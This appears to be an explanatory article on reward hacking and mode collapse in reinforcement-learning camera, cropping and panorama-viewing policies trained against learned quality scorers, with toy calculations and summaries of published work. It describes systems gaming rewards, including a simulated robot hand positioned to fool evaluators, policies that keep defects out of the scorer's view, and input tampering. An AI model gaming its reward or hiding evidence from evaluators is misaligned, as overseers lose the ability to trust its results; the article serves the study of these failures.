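# Reward hacking and mode collapse in viewing policies trained against a learned quality predictor

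## What is a viewing policy, and how does a learned scorer reward it?

A viewing policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next view based on what it has seen so far. It might choose which way to turn a camera, which part of a photograph to keep, or which patch of a panorama to inspect. Engineers can train such a policy by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a numerical reward. When nobody is available to judge every view, a second network, the learned scorer, can supply the reward by predicting how good each view is. Training this way can fail through reward hacking, in which the policy gets more reward without choosing views that serve the task, or through mode collapse, in which it comes to choose only one or a few views although others are as good or are needed.

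*GAIT* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds a camera of this kind. The camera starts at a random position in a computer model of a furnished room, then moves and turns freely for fifteen steps, with no instructions about what in the room is worth showing. After each step, a network trained on people's preferences among pictures scores the rendered view, and this score is the main part of the reward.

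### Policy, reward and policy gradient

An action is one choice of the policy, here a shift and a turn of the camera. An episode is one complete attempt of fifteen steps from a random start. The reward is the number that follows each action, and training aims for a high total over the episode. Other viewing policies have fewer actions to choose from. The cropping agent in *A2-RL* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2017) has 14, of which 13 resize, shift or reshape the crop and one ends the episode. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, say that a single number may not be able to express a whole purpose, but that it is "surprisingly flexible".

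A policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust the network's weights so that the expected reward rises. The REINFORCE rule estimates it by running the policy, then making actions that led to a high total reward more probable and actions that led to a low one less probable. In symbols, with weights θ, policy π, total reward R and a baseline b (the reward one would have expected anyway):

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇θ log π(action | what the policy has seen)

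*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) used this rule to teach a network where to place a few small glimpses before it classifies an image, and *EVA* (2026), a later glimpse model, still uses it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. PPO measures that change against the policy just before the update, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it began. A separate device, the reference penalty, penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed starting policy.

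Human opinion enters the formula only through R. If R comes from a learned scorer, how well R reflects human opinion depends on how that scorer was trained.

### How human answers become a scorer

There are two common ways to collect the answers. In the first, people rate pictures one at a time, and the average rating for an image is its mean opinion score, or MOS. For example, AVA, the photograph collection from which Li and colleagues took their training images, holds about 250,000 pictures, each rated from one to ten by several people. In the second, people say which of two pictures is better. The scorer in *GAIT* was trained on more than a million comparisons between different views cut from the same image.

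Fitting a network to comparisons is simple in outline. AlZayer, Lin and Bala (2021), in *AutoPhoto*, a robot photographer, minimise the loss

max(0, φ(worse picture) − φ(better picture) + 1)

where φ is the score. The loss reaches zero once the better picture leads by at least one point. Nothing in it fixes what a score of zero means, and scores fitted to comparisons can run below zero. In one of the rooms that Xie and colleagues used, views had a mean score of −0.38 with a standard deviation of 1.33, while the highest score was 6.12, nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A policy that climbs the score is therefore heading for very unusual views. Some of them may be splendid. They are also the views on which the scorer has had least chance to learn from people.

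A scorer is dependable only on images like those in its training set. AlZayer and colleagues tested one that Wei and colleagues had trained on crops. It ranked crops of the same image correctly in 75.8% of cases, but different photographs of the same genre in only 62.2%, where guessing would give 50%. AlZayer and colleagues' own scorer, trained on both kinds of image, reached 72.2% on crops and 84.4% on different photographs. Xie and colleagues also took their scorer from Wei and colleagues, and they judge that it works well indoors, although their camera moves between viewpoints and does not merely crop.

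A viewer of a 360-degree image sees only part of it at any moment. This visible part is called the viewport, and the ordered sequence of viewports is called a scanpath. The viewer's rating can depend on the scanpath, so the JUFE collection of panoramas gives each image four mean opinion scores, one for each combination of two starting points and two viewing times (5 and 15 seconds).

Researchers usually grade a quality predictor by two correlations with human ratings. SRCC, the Spearman rank correlation, measures how well the predictor reproduces the human order of the images. PLCC, the Pearson linear correlation, measures how close predictions and ratings lie to a straight line. For both, 1 is perfect. If people give four images the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the predictor gives them 1, 2, 3 and 10, SRCC is 1 but PLCC is about 0.89. Both figures are specific to a test set and can also change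 with the training data. *RL-ScanIQA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which the predictor VU-BOIQA has an SRCC of 0.935 on one panorama collection after training on part of it, and 0.533 on the same collection after training on a different one.

A high correlation with human ratings is less reassuring once a policy picks the images. Suppose a scorer ranks 100 pictures in exactly the human order, except that it gives the worst picture the top score. Its SRCC is still 0.94, so the error would look minor on a benchmark, but a policy free to choose among the 100 by score would pick the worst picture every time.

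### Three ways to turn a scorer into a reward

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a room has four possible views. A view's true quality is the mean rating that people would give it, and its score is the scorer's prediction of that mean. The scorer scores three views accurately but badly overrates the fourth, a mirror full of glare.

| View | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 8 | 8 |
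| Fireplace | 8 | 8 |
| Bare wall | 3 | 3 |
| Mirror | 2 | 9 |

The most direct reward is the predicted quality of the chosen view. *GAIT* multiplies this score by factors for smooth and varied movement. The designer wants a tour of good-looking views, but the policy is rewarded at every step, so it can collect the same high score repeatedly by staying at one view. Without the movement factors, a camera that goes to the mirror and stays there collects 9 per step, while one that divides its time equally among the four views collects an average of 7.

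*AutoPhoto* rewards the change in predicted quality after a move, φ(new view) − φ(old view), with small adjustments for exploration and elapsed time. It adds a final +1 or −1 depending on whether the captured photograph passes a threshold. The designer wants one good photograph by a short route, and standing still no longer earns anything. But ignoring the discount on later rewards, the changes add up to the last score minus the first. Moving from the wall (3) to the window (8) to the mirror (9) earns 5 + 1, which equals 9 − 3. The mirror is still the best place to finish, so rewarding the change removes the incentive to linger but doesn't correct the scorer's error.

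Li and colleagues keep only the sign of the change, +1 for any improvement and −1 for any loss, because training rarely settled when they used the raw difference. They also subtract a small penalty that grows with each step. The total reward then no longer depends only on where the policy starts and ends. In the toy room, the circuit wall, window, mirror, wall gives +1, +1 and −1, so each lap adds a net reward of 1 even though the policy returns to its starting point. Sixteen laps give 16, against a total step penalty of about 1.2. This example uses an invented scene and is not a finding about the cropping agent, but it shows that a formula change that looks like a technical convenience can alter what the policy is rewarded for.

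A reward based on the predicted quality or its change is score-seeking, meaning that it rises with the quality the scorer predicts for the chosen view. An accuracy-seeking reward rises instead as the prediction gets closer to a known human rating. Wang and colleagues include such a term, the negative squared error −(Q̂ − Q)², where Q̂ is the predicted quality of a panorama and Q is its MOS. The designer wants an accurate rating of the whole scene, so the policy can receive as high a reward for a bad panorama as for a good one, provided that the predictor recognises it as bad. Mnih and colleagues used a coarser accuracy-seeking reward for their glimpse policy, 1 if the classification was correct and 0 if not.

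Suppose that people rate the toy room as a whole at 5.25, the mean of its four true qualities, and that the predictor averages the scores of the views it receives. With one look, a score-seeking policy chooses the mirror, while an accuracy-seeking policy chooses the wall, because its score of 3 is the nearest to 5.25. Someone who wanted a nice picture would choose the window or the fireplace. With two looks, an accuracy-seeking policy can choose the wall and the window, whose scores average 5.5. All four views average 7, which is further from the human rating because the mirror raises the average. An accuracy-seeking reward therefore gives the policy no extra reward for choosing overrated views and may even lead it to avoid them, but it can favour a partial inspection over a complete one. It rewards a prediction close to the human rating, however the predictor reached it. Unlike a score-seeking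 reward, it also needs a human rating for every training image, which limits where people can use it.

### Reward hacking and mode collapse are separate failures

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the underlying goal, which is whatever the designer wants from the looking. Mode collapse is a narrowing of the range of behaviour, whatever its quality. To see the difference in the toy room, suppose the goal is pleasing pictures, the reward is the score, and training starts from a policy that looks at all four views equally often.

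| Policy after training | Mean score | Mean true quality | Reward hacking | Mode collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, for comparison | 7.0 | 5.25 | – | – |
| Window and fireplace equally | 8.0 | 8.0 | no | no |
| Window only | 8.0 | 8.0 | no | yes |
| Mirror 40%, each other view 20% | 7.4 | 4.6 | yes | no |
| Mirror only | 9.0 | 2.0 | yes | yes |

The policy that looks only at the window has improved by both the scorer's standard and the human one, but it no longer shows the fireplace, which is just as good. The policy that favours the mirror but still visits the whole room would pass a check on variety alone, even though its pictures have become worse. A camera stuck on one view could be following either of the two single-view policies in the table, so we can't tell from this alone whether the scorer is wrong or training stopped exploring too early. These problems need different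 repairs, and a better scorer would not fix the policy that looks only at the window.

A policy can also settle too early without a learned scorer. In *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) trained a game-playing network that attends to one region of the screen at a time, with the game's own points as the reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network never learned that the submarine must surface regularly to survive. They suggest this happened because policy gradients tend to converge on a local optimum, a solution better than its near neighbours but not the best available. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the failure concerns how the network played as much as where it looked.

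Mode collapse can happen within an image, where the policy follows the same path on every run, or across images, where it follows the same path whatever the image shows. For example, the policy in *RL-ScanIQA* chooses seven viewports in turn from 32 candidates, which allows about 34 billion sequences if repeats are counted. At test time, the system averages its predictions over 15 scanpaths per panorama. If the policy collapsed within each image, all 15 scanpaths would be the same and averaging would add nothing to a single run, though the path might still suit the panorama, covering the sky in one and the ground in another. If it collapsed across images, it might follow the horizon in every panorama, even when the sky is damaged. In a milder form of collapse across images, it would draw 15 different scanpaths, but from the same set for every image.

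Information theory gives this an exact form. Entropy, written H, measures how spread out a set of choices is. Over a collection of images, the total variety of paths splits into two parts:

H(path) = H(path | image) + I(path; image)

The first part is the variety in paths that remains when the image is fixed. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the path depends on the image. Collapse within images drives the first part to zero, and collapse across images drives the second to zero.

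Neither loss is a fault in every application. A classifier may need only one good path per image, and Xie and colleagues note that a user may want a camera that ends at the same best view from every start. The split matters when choosing a remedy, because an entropy bonus acts directly only on the first part, the entropy within each image. This bonus, which Schulman and colleagues list as an optional addition to PPO, rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. For example, a policy that picks its viewports uniformly at random has the largest possible entropy within every image, but its path does not depend on the image.

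## How can a policy raise the score without serving the goal?

In the toy room, the scorer gave the mirror a 9 and a score-seeking policy ended up staring at it. The example did not explain why the scorer was wrong. Real scorers err for different reasons, which affect how a policy finds the error and what would stop it. A policy can also raise the score without serving the goal when the scorer is right about every view it receives.

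### Picking the top score also picks errors

Suppose a policy chooses among 32 views, the number of candidate viewports in *RL-ScanIQA*. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A view's score is its true quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is independent of quality, so scores are neither too high nor too low on average across all views.

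The score is then the sum of two independent normal quantities, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is about 2.93. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The top-scored view therefore has an expected true quality of about 1.46, and the rest of its score is error. A view is more likely to score highest if its error is large and positive, so on average the scorer overestimates the view that the policy picks, even though it is unbiased over all 32.

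If ρ is the PLCC between score and true quality, scoring error accounts for a fraction 1 − ρ² of the top view's apparent advantage. That fraction is one half here, where ρ is 0.71, and would still be 19% for a better scorer with ρ = 0.9.

Even so, the policy has done fairly well. A view picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, and one picked by a perfect scorer would have an expected quality of 2.07. As long as the errors are normal, giving the policy more views to choose from makes the score overstate the gain by more, but never turns the gain into a loss.

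This changes when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that one view in fifty, good or bad, gets an extra overrating so large and variable that it alone determines the ranking. Whenever the candidates include such a view, the policy picks one that is, on average, no better than a view chosen at random.

| Candidate views | Expected top score, normal errors | Expected true quality, normal errors | Expected true quality, one view in 50 badly overrated |
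|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2.93 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| 128 | 3.67 | 1.83 | 0.14 |

In the last column, quality rises at first and then falls back towards the level of a random choice, because with 128 candidates the chance that at least one is badly overrated is about 92%. Errors this large are plausible. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy reward differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, though its examples are tasks such as traffic control and don't involve cameras.

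If the predictor's errors are independent of quality, they can remove all the benefit of selecting views by score, but they can't make the result worse than choosing views at random. The result is worse than random only if the views the predictor overrates are worse than average, as the mirror was.

A trained policy usually has to choose a view before the scorer has rated it, unlike a program that scores every candidate and keeps the best. The policy can therefore exploit only the scoring errors it can anticipate. It can anticipate them if training returns to the same scene many times, or if the overrated views share a visible feature such as glare. Errors without such a pattern average out over many scenes.

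### Views unlike the training pictures

People choose what to photograph and which photographs to keep, so a photograph collection contains few pictures of a ceiling corner, a tilted skirting board or ten centimetres of wallpaper. A camera that turns and moves freely can produce all of these, and an unrestricted cropping policy can produce narrow strips that people would be unlikely to keep. The scorer still gives each of these images a score, which may be unreliable. If the scores vary widely, some will be high, and training will pull the policy towards those images. If the scorer happens to rate all unfamiliar views low, this hacking won't occur, but the policy may miss an unusual view that people would like.

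The same problem affects image generators. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that optimisation can quickly produce images outside the scorer's training data. The generator may then drift towards extreme saturation or visual noise, which raises the score while the pictures get worse. He, Ye and colleagues treat an image as suspect when the reward scorer ranks it much higher than two other scorers do. A camera has less freedom than a generator because it can show only what is visible in the scene from some position. Its freedom also depends on its available actions, so a policy limited to a few coarse crops can produce fewer strange pictures than one that can set the camera pose freely.

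Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, isolated the effect in video games and simulated robots. In their method, a judge compares pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, and the policy trains on the output of a network fitted to these comparisons. The comparisons normally continue throughout training, so the network's training data includes the policy's current behaviour. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. On the table-tennis game Pong, the policy then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence endlessly. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the network had captured only part of the true reward, because the policy's later behaviour differed from the behaviour in the training clips. Human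 error can't explain this, because the judge was a program that compared clips by the game's real reward. A scorer fitted once to photographs, before the camera has moved, is in much the same position as the network in that variant.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a policy is raising the score without serving the goal. *MONA* (2025), a paper on limiting multi-step reward hacking, contrasts this failure with Move 37, a famously surprising move by a Go program. The move was very good, and the program could find it because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, a strategy that people don't understand could be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one that has reached a region where the reward is meaningless. An odd camera angle could be either, and only asking people about the picture will settle which.

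### Leaving the defect out of frame

A viewing policy can also raise the score of an accurate scorer by choosing which viewports it receives. Suppose 24 of a panorama's 32 viewports are clean, with a true quality of 8, and the other 8 show a damaged sky, with a true quality of 2. People rate the whole panorama at 6.5, the mean. The scorer rates every viewport correctly and predicts the panorama's quality by averaging the seven viewports that the policy chooses. A policy rewarded for a high prediction will choose seven clean viewports and obtain an 8, which is 1.5 too high.

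A more careful way of combining the views would not solve this by itself, because what the views imply about the panorama depends on how the policy chose them. Suppose that half of all panoramas are clean and half have damage in a quarter of their viewports. If the policy picks viewports at random and may repeat them, seven views of a damaged panorama will all be clean with probability 0.75⁷, about 13%. Seven clean views then make it about 88% likely that the panorama is undamaged, and a scorer trained on random views would be right to conclude this. If the policy has learned to avoid damage, all seven views will be clean whether or not the panorama is damaged, so the probability stays at 50%.

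Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation for human evaluators who see only part of what a system does. In their example, a software assistant hides the error message from a failed installation, and an optimistic user rates the silent failure above the honest one. They show that training on such ratings maximises how good the behaviour looks given what the evaluator believes. They define the overestimation error as the amount by which this apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not. In the panorama, this error is 1.5. They also prove that, when observations contain no randomness, a policy that is best in appearance but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy appears to do better than it does. In overjustification, it gives up true value to make a good impression.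 A camera would do this if it used steps to gather further proof that a clean wall was clean when it should have been checking the sky.

The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows the exact policy, a case that Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. This is why the 88% fell to 50% in the calculation. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "interference" rather than "deception" because an observer who knows the policy can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. An action interferes if another action has the same effects on the world and the reward but gives the observer strictly more information, meaning that the poorer observation could be produced from the richer one without knowing the state of the world. A tight crop that adds no detail meets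 this test when a wider one was available, because anyone could cut it out of the wider one. Turning from the sky to the ground generally does not, because neither view contains the other. The definition therefore misses turning away, the most common way a viewing policy could hide a defect.

Leaving things out is hacking only when it works against the goal. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with the same goals as the person it helps must sometimes interfere with what that person observes, for instance to communicate something only the assistant knows. Photography is largely a matter of choosing what to show. Someone who wants a pleasing picture of a street will be glad if the camera leaves the bins out, but someone who wants to know the street's condition will not. The policy and the score could be identical in both cases, but the omission is a failure only for the second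 person.

Reward hacking may also be invisible in any single view. *MONA* distinguishes single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, which requires at least two steps that would not be enough alone. It notes that the multi-step form can be much harder to detect. If a scorer rates a panorama by the worst viewport it receives, a policy has to avoid the damage in all seven choices to hide it, and an inspector who checked the views one at a time would find each one reasonable.

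### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known case of this kind comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that introduced the method of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people compared pairs of camera clips of its attempts and chose the better one. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators didn't notice the gap because the flat image gave them too little sense of depth. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

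The people comparing the robot's behaviour made the mistake first, and a network trained on their choices would reproduce it. The network could have predicted human judgement perfectly and still rewarded the wrong behaviour, so neither a larger network nor more comparisons of the same sort would have helped. The white lines worked because they changed the evidence people were judging. The post's short animation shows that this behaviour can happen, but the post gives no figure for how often it did. The robot did not control the camera, so it had to move its hand into the line of sight, whereas a viewing policy could achieve a similar alignment by moving the camera.

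A definition that bears on this case comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward function, such as a scorer, has no direct access to the state of the world. It receives an observation, and the designer assumes some relation between that observation and the features that matter for the task. In symbols,

O = O(S; Θ)

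where S stands for the task-relevant features and Θ describes how they give rise to the observation. Some variation in Θ is permissible. If a robot turns its head, for instance, the relation changes and nobody minds. An agent tampers with the input when it moves Θ outside the range that the designer intended.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which the agent sees four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add fake diamonds to its view, which they compare to little pictures taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues also explain why the definition refers to task-relevant features rather than the full state of the world. A camera with a picture held in front of it still shows whatever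 is in front of it, so its relation to the full state is intact, but it no longer shows where the diamonds are.

The grasping robot fits this definition if the designer meant the camera to show whether the fingers had closed on the object. A viewing policy is harder to classify because its whole task is to turn the head. Every viewport of the damaged panorama lies within the intended range, so no single choice of viewport counts as tampering. One could argue that the designer intended a range of paths, and that a path that never visits the sky falls outside it, but specifying that range is close to specifying the task itself. The mirror in the toy room is easier to classify, because Everitt and colleagues count visiting states that the reward function scores too highly as gaming, but not as input tampering, when the agent leaves the relation between world and observation unchanged.

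Their analysis identifies a design choice that matters for viewing policies, namely whether the agent and the reward function share the same observation. If they do, tampering can hurt the agent, because it may need the information that it spoils. For example, a camera parked against a poster that scores well can't see where to go next. Separate observations remove this drawback. A policy that planned its path from a small overview of the whole panorama, while the scorer received only the chosen viewports, could hide a defect from the scorer without losing any information itself.

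One remedy Everitt and colleagues propose is to compute the reward from the full history of actions and observations. A scorer that received the directions of the seven viewports along with the pictures could detect that none of them showed the sky, and withhold the reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. However, their construction rewards only following that one policy, and an engineer who knew the policy could simply program it. They also consider a reward based on the agent's own beliefs about the world. This could stop fake diamonds from earning reward, since an agent that predicts its future observations well has reason to keep track of the real ones. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and a belief contains no more information than the history behind it. Both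 remedies can make the reward conditional on looking at the sky, but neither can reveal the condition of a sky that the policy never looked at.

### Does the definition of a hackable proxy cover the choice of evidence?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from two rewards, the true one and the proxy that training uses in its place. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

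J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy score but lower the true quality. The toy room meets this condition because the mirror scores higher than the window but has lower quality.

A policy can raise the score while lowering true quality even when the two measures disagree very little. Suppose three views have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0 and scores of 10, 4 and 0. The scorer ranks them perfectly, so its SRCC is 1, and its PLCC is 0.97. Score and true quality also give the same ranking of the three policies that always show a single view. But a policy that picks the best or worst view with equal probability has a mean true quality of 5, below the middle view's 6, and a mean score of 5, above the middle view's 4, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

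Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy can raise a proxy reward without serving the true one. Over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But policy-gradient training adjusts probabilities and so works with randomised policies, where almost any learned scorer will be hackable.

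A hackable proxy may not do much harm. In the example with three views, the policy with the highest score is also the best by the true reward, so a policy trained until it reaches the highest score would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In practice, the danger often appears late. They describe cases from other researchers in which the proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

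The definition covers the choice of evidence if the set-up is suitable. Suppose the goal is to rate the damaged panorama accurately, so that the true reward is minus the squared error. A policy that looks at random obtains a mean prediction of 6.5 and an expected squared error of about 0.96. A policy that avoids the sky obtains a mean prediction of 8 and an expected squared error of 2.25. The second policy has a higher score but lower accuracy, which is what the definition requires. Skalse and colleagues consider only rewards that depend on the current state and action, so the state has to include a record of the views taken so far, but a designer can define it that way.

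The definition leaves out the cause of reward hacking. It does not distinguish a scorer that overrates mirrors from one that is right about every viewport, although retraining would help only the first. It also compares two fixed rewards, so it does not directly describe a scorer that changes during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues answer the charge of strictness with a different definition. They begin with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy:

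J₁(best policy by the proxy) < J₁(base policy)

In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under normal human driving. Once a policy optimises speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes are worse than under the base policy. They report the same pattern in pandemic control, blood glucose regulation and language model training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts the definition, likewise calls it less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

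This definition sorts the examples of viewing policies more sensibly. If the base policy in the toy room looks at all four views equally, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.31, and going to the mirror lowers true quality from 5.25 to 2, so the scorer counts as hackable. The scorer with the three well-ranked views does not. But a poor base policy is easy to beat, so the definition can miss large losses in quality. With 128 candidates and one view in fifty badly overrated, expected quality is 0.14, compared with about 2.6 for a perfect scorer. This still doesn't count as hacking, because random looking has an expected quality of 0.

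### What can go wrong when accuracy earns the reward

An accuracy-seeking reward penalizes a policy for inflating the score. The policy that avoids the damaged sky receives −2.25, while random looking receives −0.96 on average. Other failures are still possible, and the examples below are hypothetical cases that follow from the form of the reward.

One way is for the predictor to memorise ratings. Training can use only panoramas that people have rated, so it uses the same ones repeatedly. A large predictor may learn to recognise each panorama from almost any viewport, by a church tower or a colour cast, and output its memorised rating. Every path then earns close to the maximum reward of zero, so the term R − b in the REINFORCE rule is near zero for all of them, and the updates no longer favour good paths over bad ones. On a new panorama, the predictor has no rating to recall, and the policy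 has learned little about where to look.

A policy can also choose views that compensate for the scorer's errors. Suppose the scorer now rates every viewport 1 point too high, so that clean ones receive 9 and damaged ones 3. With two damaged viewports out of seven, close to their true share of a quarter, the average is 7.29 and the reward is −0.62. With three out of seven, the average is 6.43, close to the human rating of 6.5, and the reward is −0.005. The policy therefore learns to show too much damage. This makes its prediction for this panorama nearly correct, but on an undamaged panorama every viewport scores 9 although people rate it 8, and no choice of views can correct that. If engineers later fix the scorer without retraining the policy, it will still show too much damage, and its predictions for damaged panoramas will be too low.

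Finally, the scorer's output may stop depending on the views at all. Suppose the human ratings in a collection have a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that always outputs their mean gets an average reward of −0.25, whatever the policy does. An accurate scorer of single viewports got −0.96 from seven random looks at the damaged panorama, so a designer who watched only the squared error might prefer the constant network. A rank correlation would expose the problem, because a predictor that gives every image the same number cannot rank them.

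## What went wrong when cameras and crops were rewarded for looking good?

Researchers have trained cameras and cropping programs to raise a predicted aesthetic score. The failures they report are milder than the mirror failure in the toy room. For instance, one camera stopped moving, and one cropping agent moved away from the crops that people had drawn. The rewards usually include a term that guards against such failures, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed that term and retrained the system.

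### A tour that stopped at the best view

The camera in *GAIT* should give a tour of a furnished room. Its reward at each of the fifteen steps is

r = A × S × D inside the room's bounds, and r = −10 outside them

where A is the aesthetic score of the view, S rewards smooth movement, and D falls below 1 when the camera comes close to a pose on a list of exclusions. A good view earns about 5, so one step outside the bounds cancels two good ones.

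When Xie, Hu and colleagues trained the agent without S, it tended to move abruptly to a high-scoring view and stay there until the episode ended. Their *Supplementary Material for GAIT* lists the aesthetic scores from one run with S and one without.

| Step | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without S | 4.66 | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.59 | 5.32 | 5.30 |
| Trained with S | 2.07 | 5.66 | 4.91 | 4.10 | 4.89 | 4.33 |

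On the aesthetic score alone, the camera that stopped did about one point better. Xie and colleagues call its path trivial. Stopping is mode collapse, and it is also reward hacking because the goal was a tour. The scorer was not necessarily wrong, since the view may really have been the nicest in the room. The evidence is thin, however, because the table compares single runs, Xie and colleagues do not count how often the agent got stuck, and the people in their user study never saw a tour from the agent trained without S.

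The smoothness term compares each action with each of the previous three, using a bell curve that peaks when the two are equal. Xie and colleagues say that it penalises actions close to zero, which is true under their formula only if the camera has moved within the last three steps. Once the camera has stood still for three steps, it can stay still without penalty because each new action matches the previous three exactly. For the translation part of the term, a camera that stops suddenly after moving quickly would get about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 on its first three motionless steps and 1 on every later one.

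The trained agent kept moving anyway, but a simpler program, CMA-ES, got stuck. At each step, CMA-ES searches for the action with the highest immediate reward. In one room it stayed beside an excluded pose and made tiny movements, because any larger move would have earned less immediately. Xie and colleagues point out that a trained agent can give up reward on one step to earn more later.

Without exclusions, the trained agent ends at much the same view wherever it starts. In three runs from different starting poses, the final views scored 4.64, 4.40 and 4.76. Xie and colleagues count this as robustness, but for a user who wants several different tours, it would be mode collapse.

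They added the exclusion list for that user. For each excluded pose, they divide the camera's distance from it by a set radius and cap the result at 1. D is the smallest of these values. During training, the list holds the final poses of up to four previous episodes, each with a random radius. It uses final poses because the agent would otherwise end up at them again, whereas most random poses have low scores and the agent would avoid them anyway. After training, the user can choose the exclusions. In three runs from one start, the mean aesthetic score at the five listed steps was 4.89 with no exclusions, 4.76 with one and 4.19 with two, so the score dropped little until the second exclusion.

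### Why a product is harder to trade off than a sum

*GAIT* multiplies its reward terms, whereas *A2-RL* and *AutoPhoto* add theirs. The table below uses invented values to show the difference.

| Behaviour | A | S | A × S | A + S | A + 5S | (A + 2) × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to the best view | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Glide past a good view | 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 5.85 |
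| Glide past a poor view | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Jerk past a poor view | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With an equally weighted sum, the jump scores higher than the glide, 6.2 to 5.4. A designer who prefers the glide can reverse this by raising the weight on smoothness to 5. In a product, multiplying S by 5 would multiply every reward inside the bounds by 5 and leave their order unchanged, so the designer would have to change the shape of S instead, for example by squaring it. The effect of smoothness in a product also depends on the view. Raising S by 0.1 adds 0.6 to the reward at a view that scores 6, but only 0.1 at a view that scores 1.

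Multiplying the terms prevents a good view from making up for a very low value on another term. In the run with two exclusions, the camera came close to an excluded pose at step 12, where A was 3.83, D was 0.27 and S was 0.31. Their product is 0.32, while an equally weighted sum would be 4.41.

A more serious problem is that the terms have the opposite effect when A is negative. In the last two rows, the jerky camera gets the higher product, and approaching an excluded pose would also raise the reward. Scores below zero are common in *GAIT*. The mean scores in its three main test rooms were −0.38, 0.01 and −0.47, so if the scores are roughly symmetrical about their means, about half the views in the second room and at least half in the other two score below zero. At step 3 of one run, A was −0.30 and S was 0.21, which gives a reward of −0.06, whereas perfectly smooth movement would have given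 a lower reward of −0.30.

Because the scorer's zero point is arbitrary, a designer could add 2 to every score. This would keep the scorer's ranking of views and put the last two rows in the right order, but it would change the value of smoothness everywhere else. In a sum, the added 2 would raise every row by the same amount. The reversal probably did little harm in *GAIT*, where the camera usually left poor views within two or three steps. It could matter more in a room with few good views.

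### Did viewers agree with the reward?

Xie and colleagues asked ten people to compare pairs of tours. These viewers preferred the main trained agent to CMA-ES in all three rooms, by 28 votes to 2, 29 to 1 and 20 to 10. In the third room, an apartment, the trained agent had earned a mean reward of only 20.10, compared with 32.29 for CMA-ES. The viewers' preference there was the opposite of the ranking by reward, although 30 votes from ten people are not strong evidence. On aesthetic content alone, the trained agent won by 230 votes to 40 across the three rooms, but Xie and colleagues describe this difference as not significant, so their printed significance values probably belong to other comparisons.

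Every tour in the study came from a method that optimised the same reward, so the votes could not reveal a flaw that all the tours shared, and they may have shared one. In two offices, the agents mostly headed for a blue display with a world map on it, and in another room, one agent headed for the pillows on a bed, one of which had an owl pattern. Views of the display scored higher, but nobody asked people whether they liked those views as much as the scores implied. The main agent trained for 3 million steps, or 200,000 episodes, in one room, which gave it ample opportunity to learn what the scorer overrates there.

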